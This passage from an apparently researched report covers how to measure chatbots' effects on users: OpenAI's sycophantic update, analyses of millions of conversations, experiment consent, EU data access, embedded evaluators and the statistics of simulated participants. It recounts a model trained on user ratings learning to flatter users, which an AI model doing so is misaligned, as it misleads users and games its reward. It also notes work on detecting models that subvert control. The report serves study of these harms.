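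OpenAI initially attributed the problem to a combination of several changes. One was training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The product test counted the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to earn approval through flattery would tend to do well, and the test was unlikely to catch the fault.

OpenAI's account describes the model's behaviour but doesn't measure what happened to users, so it can't show how much harm the update caused. OpenAI recognised the problem three days after the rollout began, which shows that watching real use can reveal problems quickly. But by then the update had reached everyone who used the model.

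OpenAI said it would start testing for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. The company would still have to follow up with users of different versions to find out how sycophancy affects people.

### What 3 million conversations could show

Companies can also study ordinary use without running an experiment. Phang and colleagues had a language model answer up to 25 questions about each of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, such as whether the user seemed lonely or the chatbot used a pet name. No person read the conversations. The researchers compared heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, meaning anyone who had been among its top 1,000 users on at least one day, with a random sample of people who used it. They also received 4,076 survey responses.

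Heavy users showed these emotional signs more often than the random sample did, and some of the signs more than twice as often, but most heavy users rarely or never showed most of them. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth or so, and a small number of people showed them in more than half of their conversations. A trial that recruited 981 people would probably not include even one such person, whereas the company can find them in its records.

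The researchers could not tell what caused these patterns. Over three months, some heavy users' conversations became more emotional and others' became less so. The chatbot's behaviour might explain this, but so might events in people's lives, which OpenAI knew too little about. The survey was also limited because people chose whether to answer it and it appeared only on ChatGPT's website, although voice mode was at first available only on phones. The researchers could compare survey answers with conversations for only about 400 people.

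Data on ordinary use can mislead a company about whether talking to a chatbot makes people more emotional than typing to it. In a preliminary set of 398,707 conversations, most of the signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text ones. But when the MIT and OpenAI trial assigned people to voice or text at random, the researchers found no clear evidence that voice users showed more of the signs. They suggest that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

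OpenAI later estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, an October 2025 post, that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With about 800 million weekly users, that meant roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, though the groups may overlap.

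These numbers measure how much distress users express to ChatGPT, but not whether ChatGPT makes it better or worse. OpenAI also said that an update had reduced the share of responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%, but that figure measures the model's output rather than its effect on users.

But the estimates would help researchers plan a trial of effects on users. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a week, a trial would need about 16,000 people per group to detect a doubling and about a million per group to detect a relative change of 10%. OpenAI has enough users to measure even a modest improvement from a new safeguard by comparing a version that has it with an existing one.

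### Experiments without specific consent

Phang and colleagues write that a company should tell users about any experiment on their emotional well-being and let them choose whether to take part. Facebook did neither in the best-known experiment of this kind, which Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) describe in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. The experiment involved 689,003 people and ran for a week in January 2012. Facebook withheld some positive posts from one group of users' news feeds and some negative posts from another's.

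When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by about 0.1 percentage points. With about 155,000 people per group, the experiment could detect effects as small as 0.01 standard deviations. But it measured emotion by counting words, and someone can write a gloomier post without feeling worse.

The researchers treated agreement to Facebook's data policy as consent. After a public outcry, the journal published a statement of concern that the study might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Cornell University had decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had worked only with the results.

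In most of the United States, a company that spends its own money can test a chatbot's effect on loneliness without outside review, as long as it obeys privacy and consumer protection laws. The main federal rules for research on people, known as the Common Rule, apply mostly to research that federal agencies carry out or fund. Separate rules cover trials of drugs and medical devices. The Common Rule also defines research as work designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, so a company that compares two versions of a product only to decide which to release can argue that it isn't doing research. Some states go further, including Maryland, which extends the federal standards to all research on people.

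This gives companies a reason not to publish their tests. The public learned about the Facebook experiment because the researchers published it, and a company that never publishes its tests can avoid similar criticism.

Ethics review doesn't guarantee consent either. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In some comments, the AI posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. Others were tailored to a user's age, sex and politics, which a language model had guessed from the user's earlier posts. A university ethics commission had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI, but its advice was not binding.

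Because the experiment was secret, it avoided a weakness of the consented persuasion trials, whose participants knew that someone might try to persuade them. A draft of the study reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did, but the human figure came from ordinary commenters, not a randomised group. The researchers decided not to publish the study because of the anger that followed when the moderators made the experiment public, so others have had little chance to assess the result.

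### Changes that nobody tests

Companies often change their chatbots, and users don't give specific consent to those changes either. OpenAI exposed everyone who used the model to its sycophantic update. Defenders of live testing argue that a test exposes fewer people than a full release and at least gives the company a chance to learn what the change does. They find it odd to require special consent for trying a new version on 24,000 people but not for giving it to 400 million.

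Many people object to an experiment that compares two policies even when they would accept either policy on its own. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a list of safety steps, and can print the steps on their badges or hang them on a poster. Participants were more likely to object when the director tested both methods on patients than when the director chose one for everybody.

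The argument for testing is persuasive when a company could reasonably give either version to everyone and doesn't know which is better. It is weaker when the company already suspects one version is harmful, or would never release it. Testing a chatbot told to argue covertly against its users' political views, for instance, needs a better justification than the fact that products change all the time. The argument also depends on the company looking for harm. A test that records only use and ratings exposes people to much the same risk but may reveal nothing about it.

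A company could combine the two routes by inviting its users to join a panel for well-being studies, then randomly assigning those who agree to different versions. If only 1% agreed, it would need to invite 4.8 million people, or about 1.2% of 400 million users, to get 48,000 participants. People who join might be less vulnerable than those who refuse, so the result might not apply to everyone, but the comparison within the panel would be fair. OpenAI has said that it plans to let users opt in to an "alpha" phase to try some updates and give feedback before release. This phase could start such a panel if the company also measured how the updates affected people.

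### What outsiders can see

Researchers outside a company usually can't check its product tests, but European law may soon give them more access. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that it was the first AI chatbot in that tier. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

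OpenAI will then have to assess the risks its service creates. According to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, these include harm to users' physical and mental well-being. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the law gives researchers two kinds of access. Vetted researchers can request internal data to study such risks and whether OpenAI's response is adequate. Other researchers, including some at non-profits, have a right only to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which will reveal little about private conversations.

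How far the first kind of access will extend is uncertain. The Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine because 159.1 million people in the EU use its search function, but someone who confides in ChatGPT may never use that function. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating ordinary chat as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess, but regulators have not settled the question. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that data access comes with safeguards for confidential information and trade secrets, which could lead to further disputes.

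The law lets researchers request data but not run experiments on ChatGPT's users. Still, the Commission's 2025 data access rules list A/B test results as an example of what vetted researchers can request. If OpenAI had tested two versions of ChatGPT and recorded only how much people used each one, researchers might be able to look for signs of harm in the same groups.

Some companies also offer access voluntarily. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions design their own studies of Claude conversations. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* identifies them as METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford, each of which studied about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's software sorted the conversations into categories and gave the researchers a description and conversation count for each. Anthropic limited its right to review their work to a few concerns,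 such as privacy and misuse.

The researchers never saw the conversations or any user identifiers, so they could learn how often people discuss loneliness with Claude, but not whether the same people were lonelier two months later.

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began letting outside assessors work inside the companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The material they may see includes saved copies of models, source code, and training and evaluation data, according to an OpenAI list quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive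 than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

The assessors at OpenAI do not appear to have access to records of individual users. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the models' raw reasoning, transcripts from training and evaluation runs, and some internal tests, but no user data. Transluce will study how well those tests detect manipulation by a model, which is a different question from whether the model has manipulated anyone. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert efforts to control them.

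METR has broader access at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this access "employee-like", but it is unclear whether it includes users' conversations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

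To check whether a product test had missed a harm, assessors would need to know which version each user received and what happened to them afterwards. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during its six weeks there, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The two organisations intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not yet agreed on the details.

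## How many human participants simulation can save

Researchers without access to a company's users have to recruit and pay participants, so they would benefit most from needing fewer. They can add simulated answers to human ones when they analyze the results, or use simulated participants beforehand to plan a better study.

### Correcting a simulated average

Researchers usually combine human and simulated answers through prediction-powered inference, a form of statistical calibration. Suppose they want to know how strongly a population supports a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They ask 1,000 people chosen at random, and have a language model predict each person's answer from a profile. The model also predicts answers from the profiles of 10,000 other people in the same population, whom the researchers never contact.

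The model's predictions average 58 for the 10,000 profiles and 57 for the 1,000 people, whose real answers average 50. The predictions for those people are therefore 7 points too high on average. Subtracting 7 from 58 gives a corrected estimate of 51.

Without the model, the estimate would have been 50. The model adds one point because it predicted support of 57 among participants and 58 in the wider population, which suggests that the sample happened to include a few too many opponents.

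The size of the model's error makes no difference to the result. If the model had rated everyone 20 points higher, its averages would have been 78 and 77, its measured error 27, and the corrected estimate still 51. In general, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_{\text{sim}} - \bar{f}_{\text{people}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the average human answer, $\bar{f}_{\text{sim}}$ and $\bar{f}_{\text{people}}$ are the average predictions for the simulated cases and for the people who answered, and $\lambda$ is a weight, set to 1 in the example. The same model makes both sets of predictions for random samples from the same population, so the difference in brackets is zero on average. For any fixed weight, the estimate therefore equals the true value on average, even if the predictions are random numbers.

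A bad simulator can still add noise. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) shows that predictions that are given a weight of 1 and vary as much as the answers improve a trial's precision only if their correlation with the answers is above 0.5. Researchers therefore choose the weight that gives the most precise estimate, and this weight is close to zero when the predictions are useless. Choosing the weight from the same data used for the estimate introduces a slight bias, but *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (Broska and Howes, 2026) notes that this bias shrinks quickly as the sample grows.

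The correction works only if both samples represent the same population. Answers from adult volunteers can't correct a model's errors about teenagers.

### Effective sample size

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, measure the benefit as an effective sample size, the number of people who would alone give the same precision as the mixed sample. With $n$ people, $k$ simulated cases per person and the best weight, it is

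$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n(k+1)}{k(1-r^2)+1}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the model's predictions and people's answers. With 1,000 people, 10 simulated cases per person and an $r$ of 0.5, this gives 11,000 / 8.5, or about 1,294. Unlimited simulation would raise it only to 1,333, because the formula approaches $n/(1-r^2)$ as $k$ grows.

Simulation can therefore save at most a share $r^2$ of the participants. The table applies this to the trial of 3,200 people that Lehr's rule requires for an effect of 0.1 standard deviations:

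| Correlation $r$ | Largest possible saving | People still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 3,168 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 3,072 |
| 0.36 | 13% | 2,785 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 2,400 |
| 0.71 | 50% | about 1,600 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 608 |

The $r$ in this formula measures how well the model predicts differences between individuals, and in a trial those individuals must be in the same group. A model that predicts only that the treatment raises everyone's score by 5 points therefore has an $r$ of zero. GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 in the comparison with 70 experiments measures how well it predicted differences between experiments. Using it here would wrongly suggest a saving of 72%.

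*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) uses a thought experiment to distinguish matching group results from predicting how individuals differ. If simulated answers reproduce the human average and treatment effect perfectly, shuffling them at random among the people in each group leaves both unchanged. But the shuffled answers contain no information about who gave which response, so they can't reduce the number of human participants needed. Conversely, a model that rates everyone 20 points too high but puts people in the right order can save many participants.

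Whether simulation is worth using also depends on its cost. The software package ppi_py, which implements prediction-powered inference, includes a formula for the cheapest mix of people and predictions. If a person costs $5, a prediction costs one cent and $r$ is 0.36, the best mix costs about 10% less than using people alone. Simulated conversations can cost far more. GPT-5.6 Sol cost roughly $2 per usable conversation in the test of simulated users, and at that price, the best mix under the same formula includes no simulation.

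### What studies have gained

Jessica Hullman's blog post *Validating language models as study participants* reports gains of up to about 15% in existing demonstrations, even when simulated answers far outnumber human ones. With a 15% gain, 1,000 people provide as much information as 1,150 would without simulation, or a study can use about 13% fewer people for the same result.

Hullman and colleagues describe two demonstrations. In one, Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas and reached an effective sample size of at most 11,275. By their formula, that corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.35.

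The other demonstration, *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025), used survey questions about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. It tested four ways of simulating answers, two that relied on prompts and two that fine-tuned the model on survey data. Before correction, the methods' average errors ranged from 35% to 86% of the true value. Correcting the results with 100 human answers reduced the average errors to between 3% and 5%. Even a perfect method would leave some error, because 100 people are a small sample.

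The gains in precision were smaller. The methods increased the effective sample size by between 1% and 7% on average across the three questions, and by 14% at best, for diet. When the researchers fixed the weight at 1, the effective sample size fell by about a third or more, so ignoring the simulation would have been better. The models were small and dated from 2024 or earlier, and better models might produce larger gains.

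Researchers also have to decide how to divide human answers between fine-tuning the model and correcting it. They can't simply use the same answers for both, because a model makes unusually small errors on answers it has trained on. With 1,000 human answers, Krsteski and colleagues found the smallest error when they used 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. But if those 200 people answered the question under study, the researchers could instead average all 1,000 answers. To match that average, the method would have to make the other 800 answers as precise as 1,000, a gain of 25%, which is more than any of these demonstrations achieved.

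The Swedish vaccination trial in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* had the same problem on a larger scale. The researchers fine-tuned models on a pilot group of 1,657 people and used the predictions to improve an estimate from another 1,657. The best gain, 15%, was equivalent to adding about 250 people to the main sample, while including the pilot group itself would have added 1,657.

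That trial also supports the formula. Across 85 combinations of model, training method and treatment, the predicted and actual gains differed by an average of only 0.01 (for example, 1.10 predicted and 1.09 actual). The gains depended on using the model's probabilities rather than simulated yes-or-no answers. If a model gives one person a 60% chance of getting vaccinated and another a 40% chance, converting those chances into yes-or-no answers will often put the two in the wrong order. When the researchers did this with the models trained on the pilot, the average gain fell from 10% to 2%.

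The savings are limited partly because people often answer the same question differently on different days, which limits how accurately any method can predict their answers. If people's answers on two occasions correlate at 0.6, even perfect knowledge of their settled opinions would reduce the number of participants needed by at most 60%.

Language models are far from that limit. Wang and colleagues repeated 12 behavioural studies with digital twins and added one on political beliefs, where knowing someone's party should have helped prediction. The twins could reproduce average effects but did little to predict who would differ from the average. Newer models and fuller profiles did not reliably reduce the number of people needed. At the correlation of 0.197 found in the Columbia study, a trial of 3,200 people would need at most 124 fewer with digital twins.

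### What remains after ordinary baseline questions

van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, describe seven estimators for randomised trials, six of which use predictions. Some choose a separate weight for each group, which helps when a model predicts treated people less well than untreated ones. Others have the model predict each simulated person's answer both with and without the treatment. Subtracting one prediction from the other removes much of what makes that person's score high or low in either case, so the predicted effect is less noisy. According to *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, estimators of this family can be unbiased even in small samples.

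In van Loon and Kanopka's example, a researcher has $5,000, each participant costs $5 and each prediction costs one cent. The software recommends 970 participants and 7,500 simulated cases, which together give about the same precision as 1,900 participants alone. But the example uses artificial data in which predictions and answers correlate at about 0.64 in one group and 0.77 in the other, roughly twice the correlations in the demonstrations with real data. The recommended plan still spends 97% of the budget on participants, even with these stronger correlations.

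Arbour and colleagues argue that trials don't need a new estimator because researchers can add the model's prediction to an ordinary regression, along with age, starting score and other baseline information. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) recommends a similar approach. The regression gives useless predictions almost no weight, and researchers need predictions only for the people in the trial, not for thousands of simulated others.

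The regression also makes it easier to see what the language model adds. Arbour and colleagues cite a review of eight large social experiments in which ordinary baseline information reduced the variance of the estimated effect by a median of about 25%. In 50 medical trials, the median reduction was 13% for continuous outcomes and 5% for yes-or-no outcomes.

Persuasion trials have especially good baseline information because participants usually rate the policy before the conversation. If the ratings before and after correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first rating saves 64% of participants, reducing a group of 1,600 to 576. A model's predictions can save more only if they explain some of the variation that remains. If they correlate at 0.36 with that variation, they save another 13% of the 576, or about 75 people. Without the first rating, the same correlation would have saved 207 of the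 1,600.

Similarly, in Sweden, a regression on four questions about vaccination came within 3 percentage points of the best model's gain for every treatment. Language models have a clearer advantage when the baseline information is text, such as an interview or a description of someone's circumstances. In the eight-week trial of covert persuasion, users had four weeks of ordinary conversations with the chatbot before the researchers assigned them to groups. A model might find useful information in those conversations that a short questionnaire would miss. It should not use conversations from after the assignment, because the treatment may have changed them, and adjusting for those changes could hide part of the treatment's effect.

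Better study design can reduce the number of participants needed by more than either kind of adjustment. A second vaccination trial, in Ghana, assigned whole villages to treatments. Using the models produced no detectable gain, but the researchers calculated that collecting the same number of answers from more villages would have cut the standard error by 31 to 41%. The typical improvement was equivalent to having 2.7 times as many participants. Studies that assign chatbots to whole schools or workplaces face the same choice between including more groups and surveying more people in each.

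Researchers also have to account for such groupings when they calculate uncertainty. Broska and Howes found that ordinary prediction-powered intervals, applied to related images from television news, contained the true value less than 60% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Twenty daily ratings from one chatbot user are similarly related, so they provide less information than one rating from each of twenty users.

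### Simulated pilots

A simulated pilot can save a whole study by finding a fault before anyone takes part. This use requires the least from the simulator. Researchers can look for misunderstood questions, as in *UnexpectedParrots*, and check that attention tests work and that each answer leads to the right next question. A few simulated run-throughs might have caught the template that showed the coin-flip questions in a fixed order, even if the simulated participants had answered nothing like people.

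Simulated participants are less likely than real ones to reveal that a study is boring, tiring or physically difficult, so researchers still need a small human pilot to check for these problems.

A simulated pilot is a poor way to choose a sample size because simulators tend to exaggerate effects. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting $d$ in Lehr's rule to the smallest effect that would change their decision. That value depends on how much harm they are willing to miss, so they don't need to forecast the effect. Hullman and colleagues suggest using a language model to generate artificial data under different assumptions, so that researchers can check whether their planned analysis would find an effect they built into the data.

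Researchers who plan to use prediction-powered inference also need to know $r$ in advance. Van Loon and Kanopka suggest a pilot with 100 people and 200 simulated cases. But if $r$ is 0.36 in a sample of 100 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.52, so the saving could be anywhere from 3% to 27%. It is safer to recruit as many people as the study would need without simulation and treat any gain from simulation as a bonus.

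### Choosing what to test on people

The largest potential savings come from using simulation to decide which messages or model versions to test, as Zhu and colleagues recommend. Testing 48 of them with 1,600 people each takes 76,800 people. If researchers use a simulator to pick the 12 most promising, they need only 19,200.

Screening can also fail badly. Hullman and colleagues report that language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects in the experiments Cui and colleagues repeated. But depending on the model, the simulations also showed significant effects in up to 83% of cases where the human study had found none. Suppose a researcher has 100 messages, of which 10 work, and a simulator with both of those rates. It would select about 8 of the 10 that work and 75 of the 90 that don't, so only about one in ten of the selected messages would work, about the same as if the researcher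 had chosen at random. The two rates may come from different models, and some of the human studies may have missed real effects, but a simulator that shows effects almost everywhere is still not much use for screening.

The Swedish trial shows how screening treatments with a language model can discard one that works. The trial compared five ways of influencing vaccination, and only a payment of 200 kronor had a statistically significant effect. Of the five language models the researchers tested as released, none ranked the payment first, and two ranked it fourth. A researcher who kept only the top three treatments from either of those two models would have dropped the only one that detectably worked.

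In safety research, the discarded case may be the most harmful one. Suppose a developer has eight versions of a chatbot and wants to know how much each increases emotional dependence, in points on a scale:

| Version | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Simulated effect | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 5 |

The simulator ranks the first seven versions in the correct order and exaggerates their effects by a constant factor. It underestimates H, perhaps because H creates dependence through a habit that takes weeks to form. The correlation between real and simulated effects is still 0.76, which would look good in a validation study. If the developer tests only the four versions with the highest simulated effects, it will test D, E, F and G and never learn that H is the worst.

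An advertiser loses little by missing the best of eight messages if the second best is nearly as good. But a developer that releases H exposes its users to the harm the study was meant to find. The risk is greatest for new kinds of behaviour, which a simulator has had the least opportunity to learn about.

A developer can reduce the risk by letting the simulator add versions to the test but never remove one that experts have a specific reason to worry about. The developer can also test a random sample of the rejected versions on people. If the simulator rejects 40 versions and the developer tests eight, the sample has only a 20% chance of including the worst one. But over many rounds, these tests would show how often the simulator misses something serious.

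### Which safety questions gain most

Research on persuasion gains the most from simulation. Researchers often have dozens of messages or model versions to choose from, the treatment is text, and the outcome is usually an answer given minutes later. Simulators have ranked treatments best under these conditions. Most of the saving in participants would come from better screening, since collecting a rating before the conversation already provides much of the benefit that prediction-powered inference could. Simulation helps less with actions such as signing a petition, because the methods that changed opinions the most were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

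Simulation saves fewer participants in research on overreliance, because simulated users have been poor at predicting when people rely on AI and which medical scenarios they find difficult. Researchers can still reduce the number of human decisions they need by first running the AI system alone on questions with known answers. With the lung pathology model, for example, they could collect 100 errors beforehand and mix them with 900 correct answers. People would then make 1,000 decisions instead of more than 4,000, though seeing errors more often might make them more careful.

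Each participant saved would cut the most money from trials of weapons-related laboratory work. The Active Site trial cost about $12,400 per participant. But its main outcome was rare, and rare outcomes keep $r$ low even when a model predicts each person's chance of success well. Suppose half of novices have a 2% chance of completing the core tasks and the other half have an 11% chance. A model that correctly identified which half each person was in would save only about 3% of participants, because most people in both halves fail. Simulation could help more with the computer-based planning, where success is more common, than with the work done by hand.

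Simulation helps least in research on psychological harm. For common problems such as loneliness, a person's score at the start is likely to be a better predictor than a simulation. Severe harm is even rarer than the outcome in the laboratory trial. Suppose one user in 10,000 develops psychosis in a year, and a model can identify the 1% of users who account for half of the cases. Using those predictions in the analysis would reduce the number of participants needed by about 0.24%, or fewer than 600 of the 240,000 in each group.

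The same predictions would be much more useful for deciding whom to recruit. Among that 1%, the yearly rate would be one in 200, and a study could detect a doubling with 4,800 people per group. The result would apply only to high-risk users. An ethics board would be more likely to approve a trial that gave them a new safeguard than one that exposed them to a suspected danger. Each participant would still have to use the chatbot for a year.
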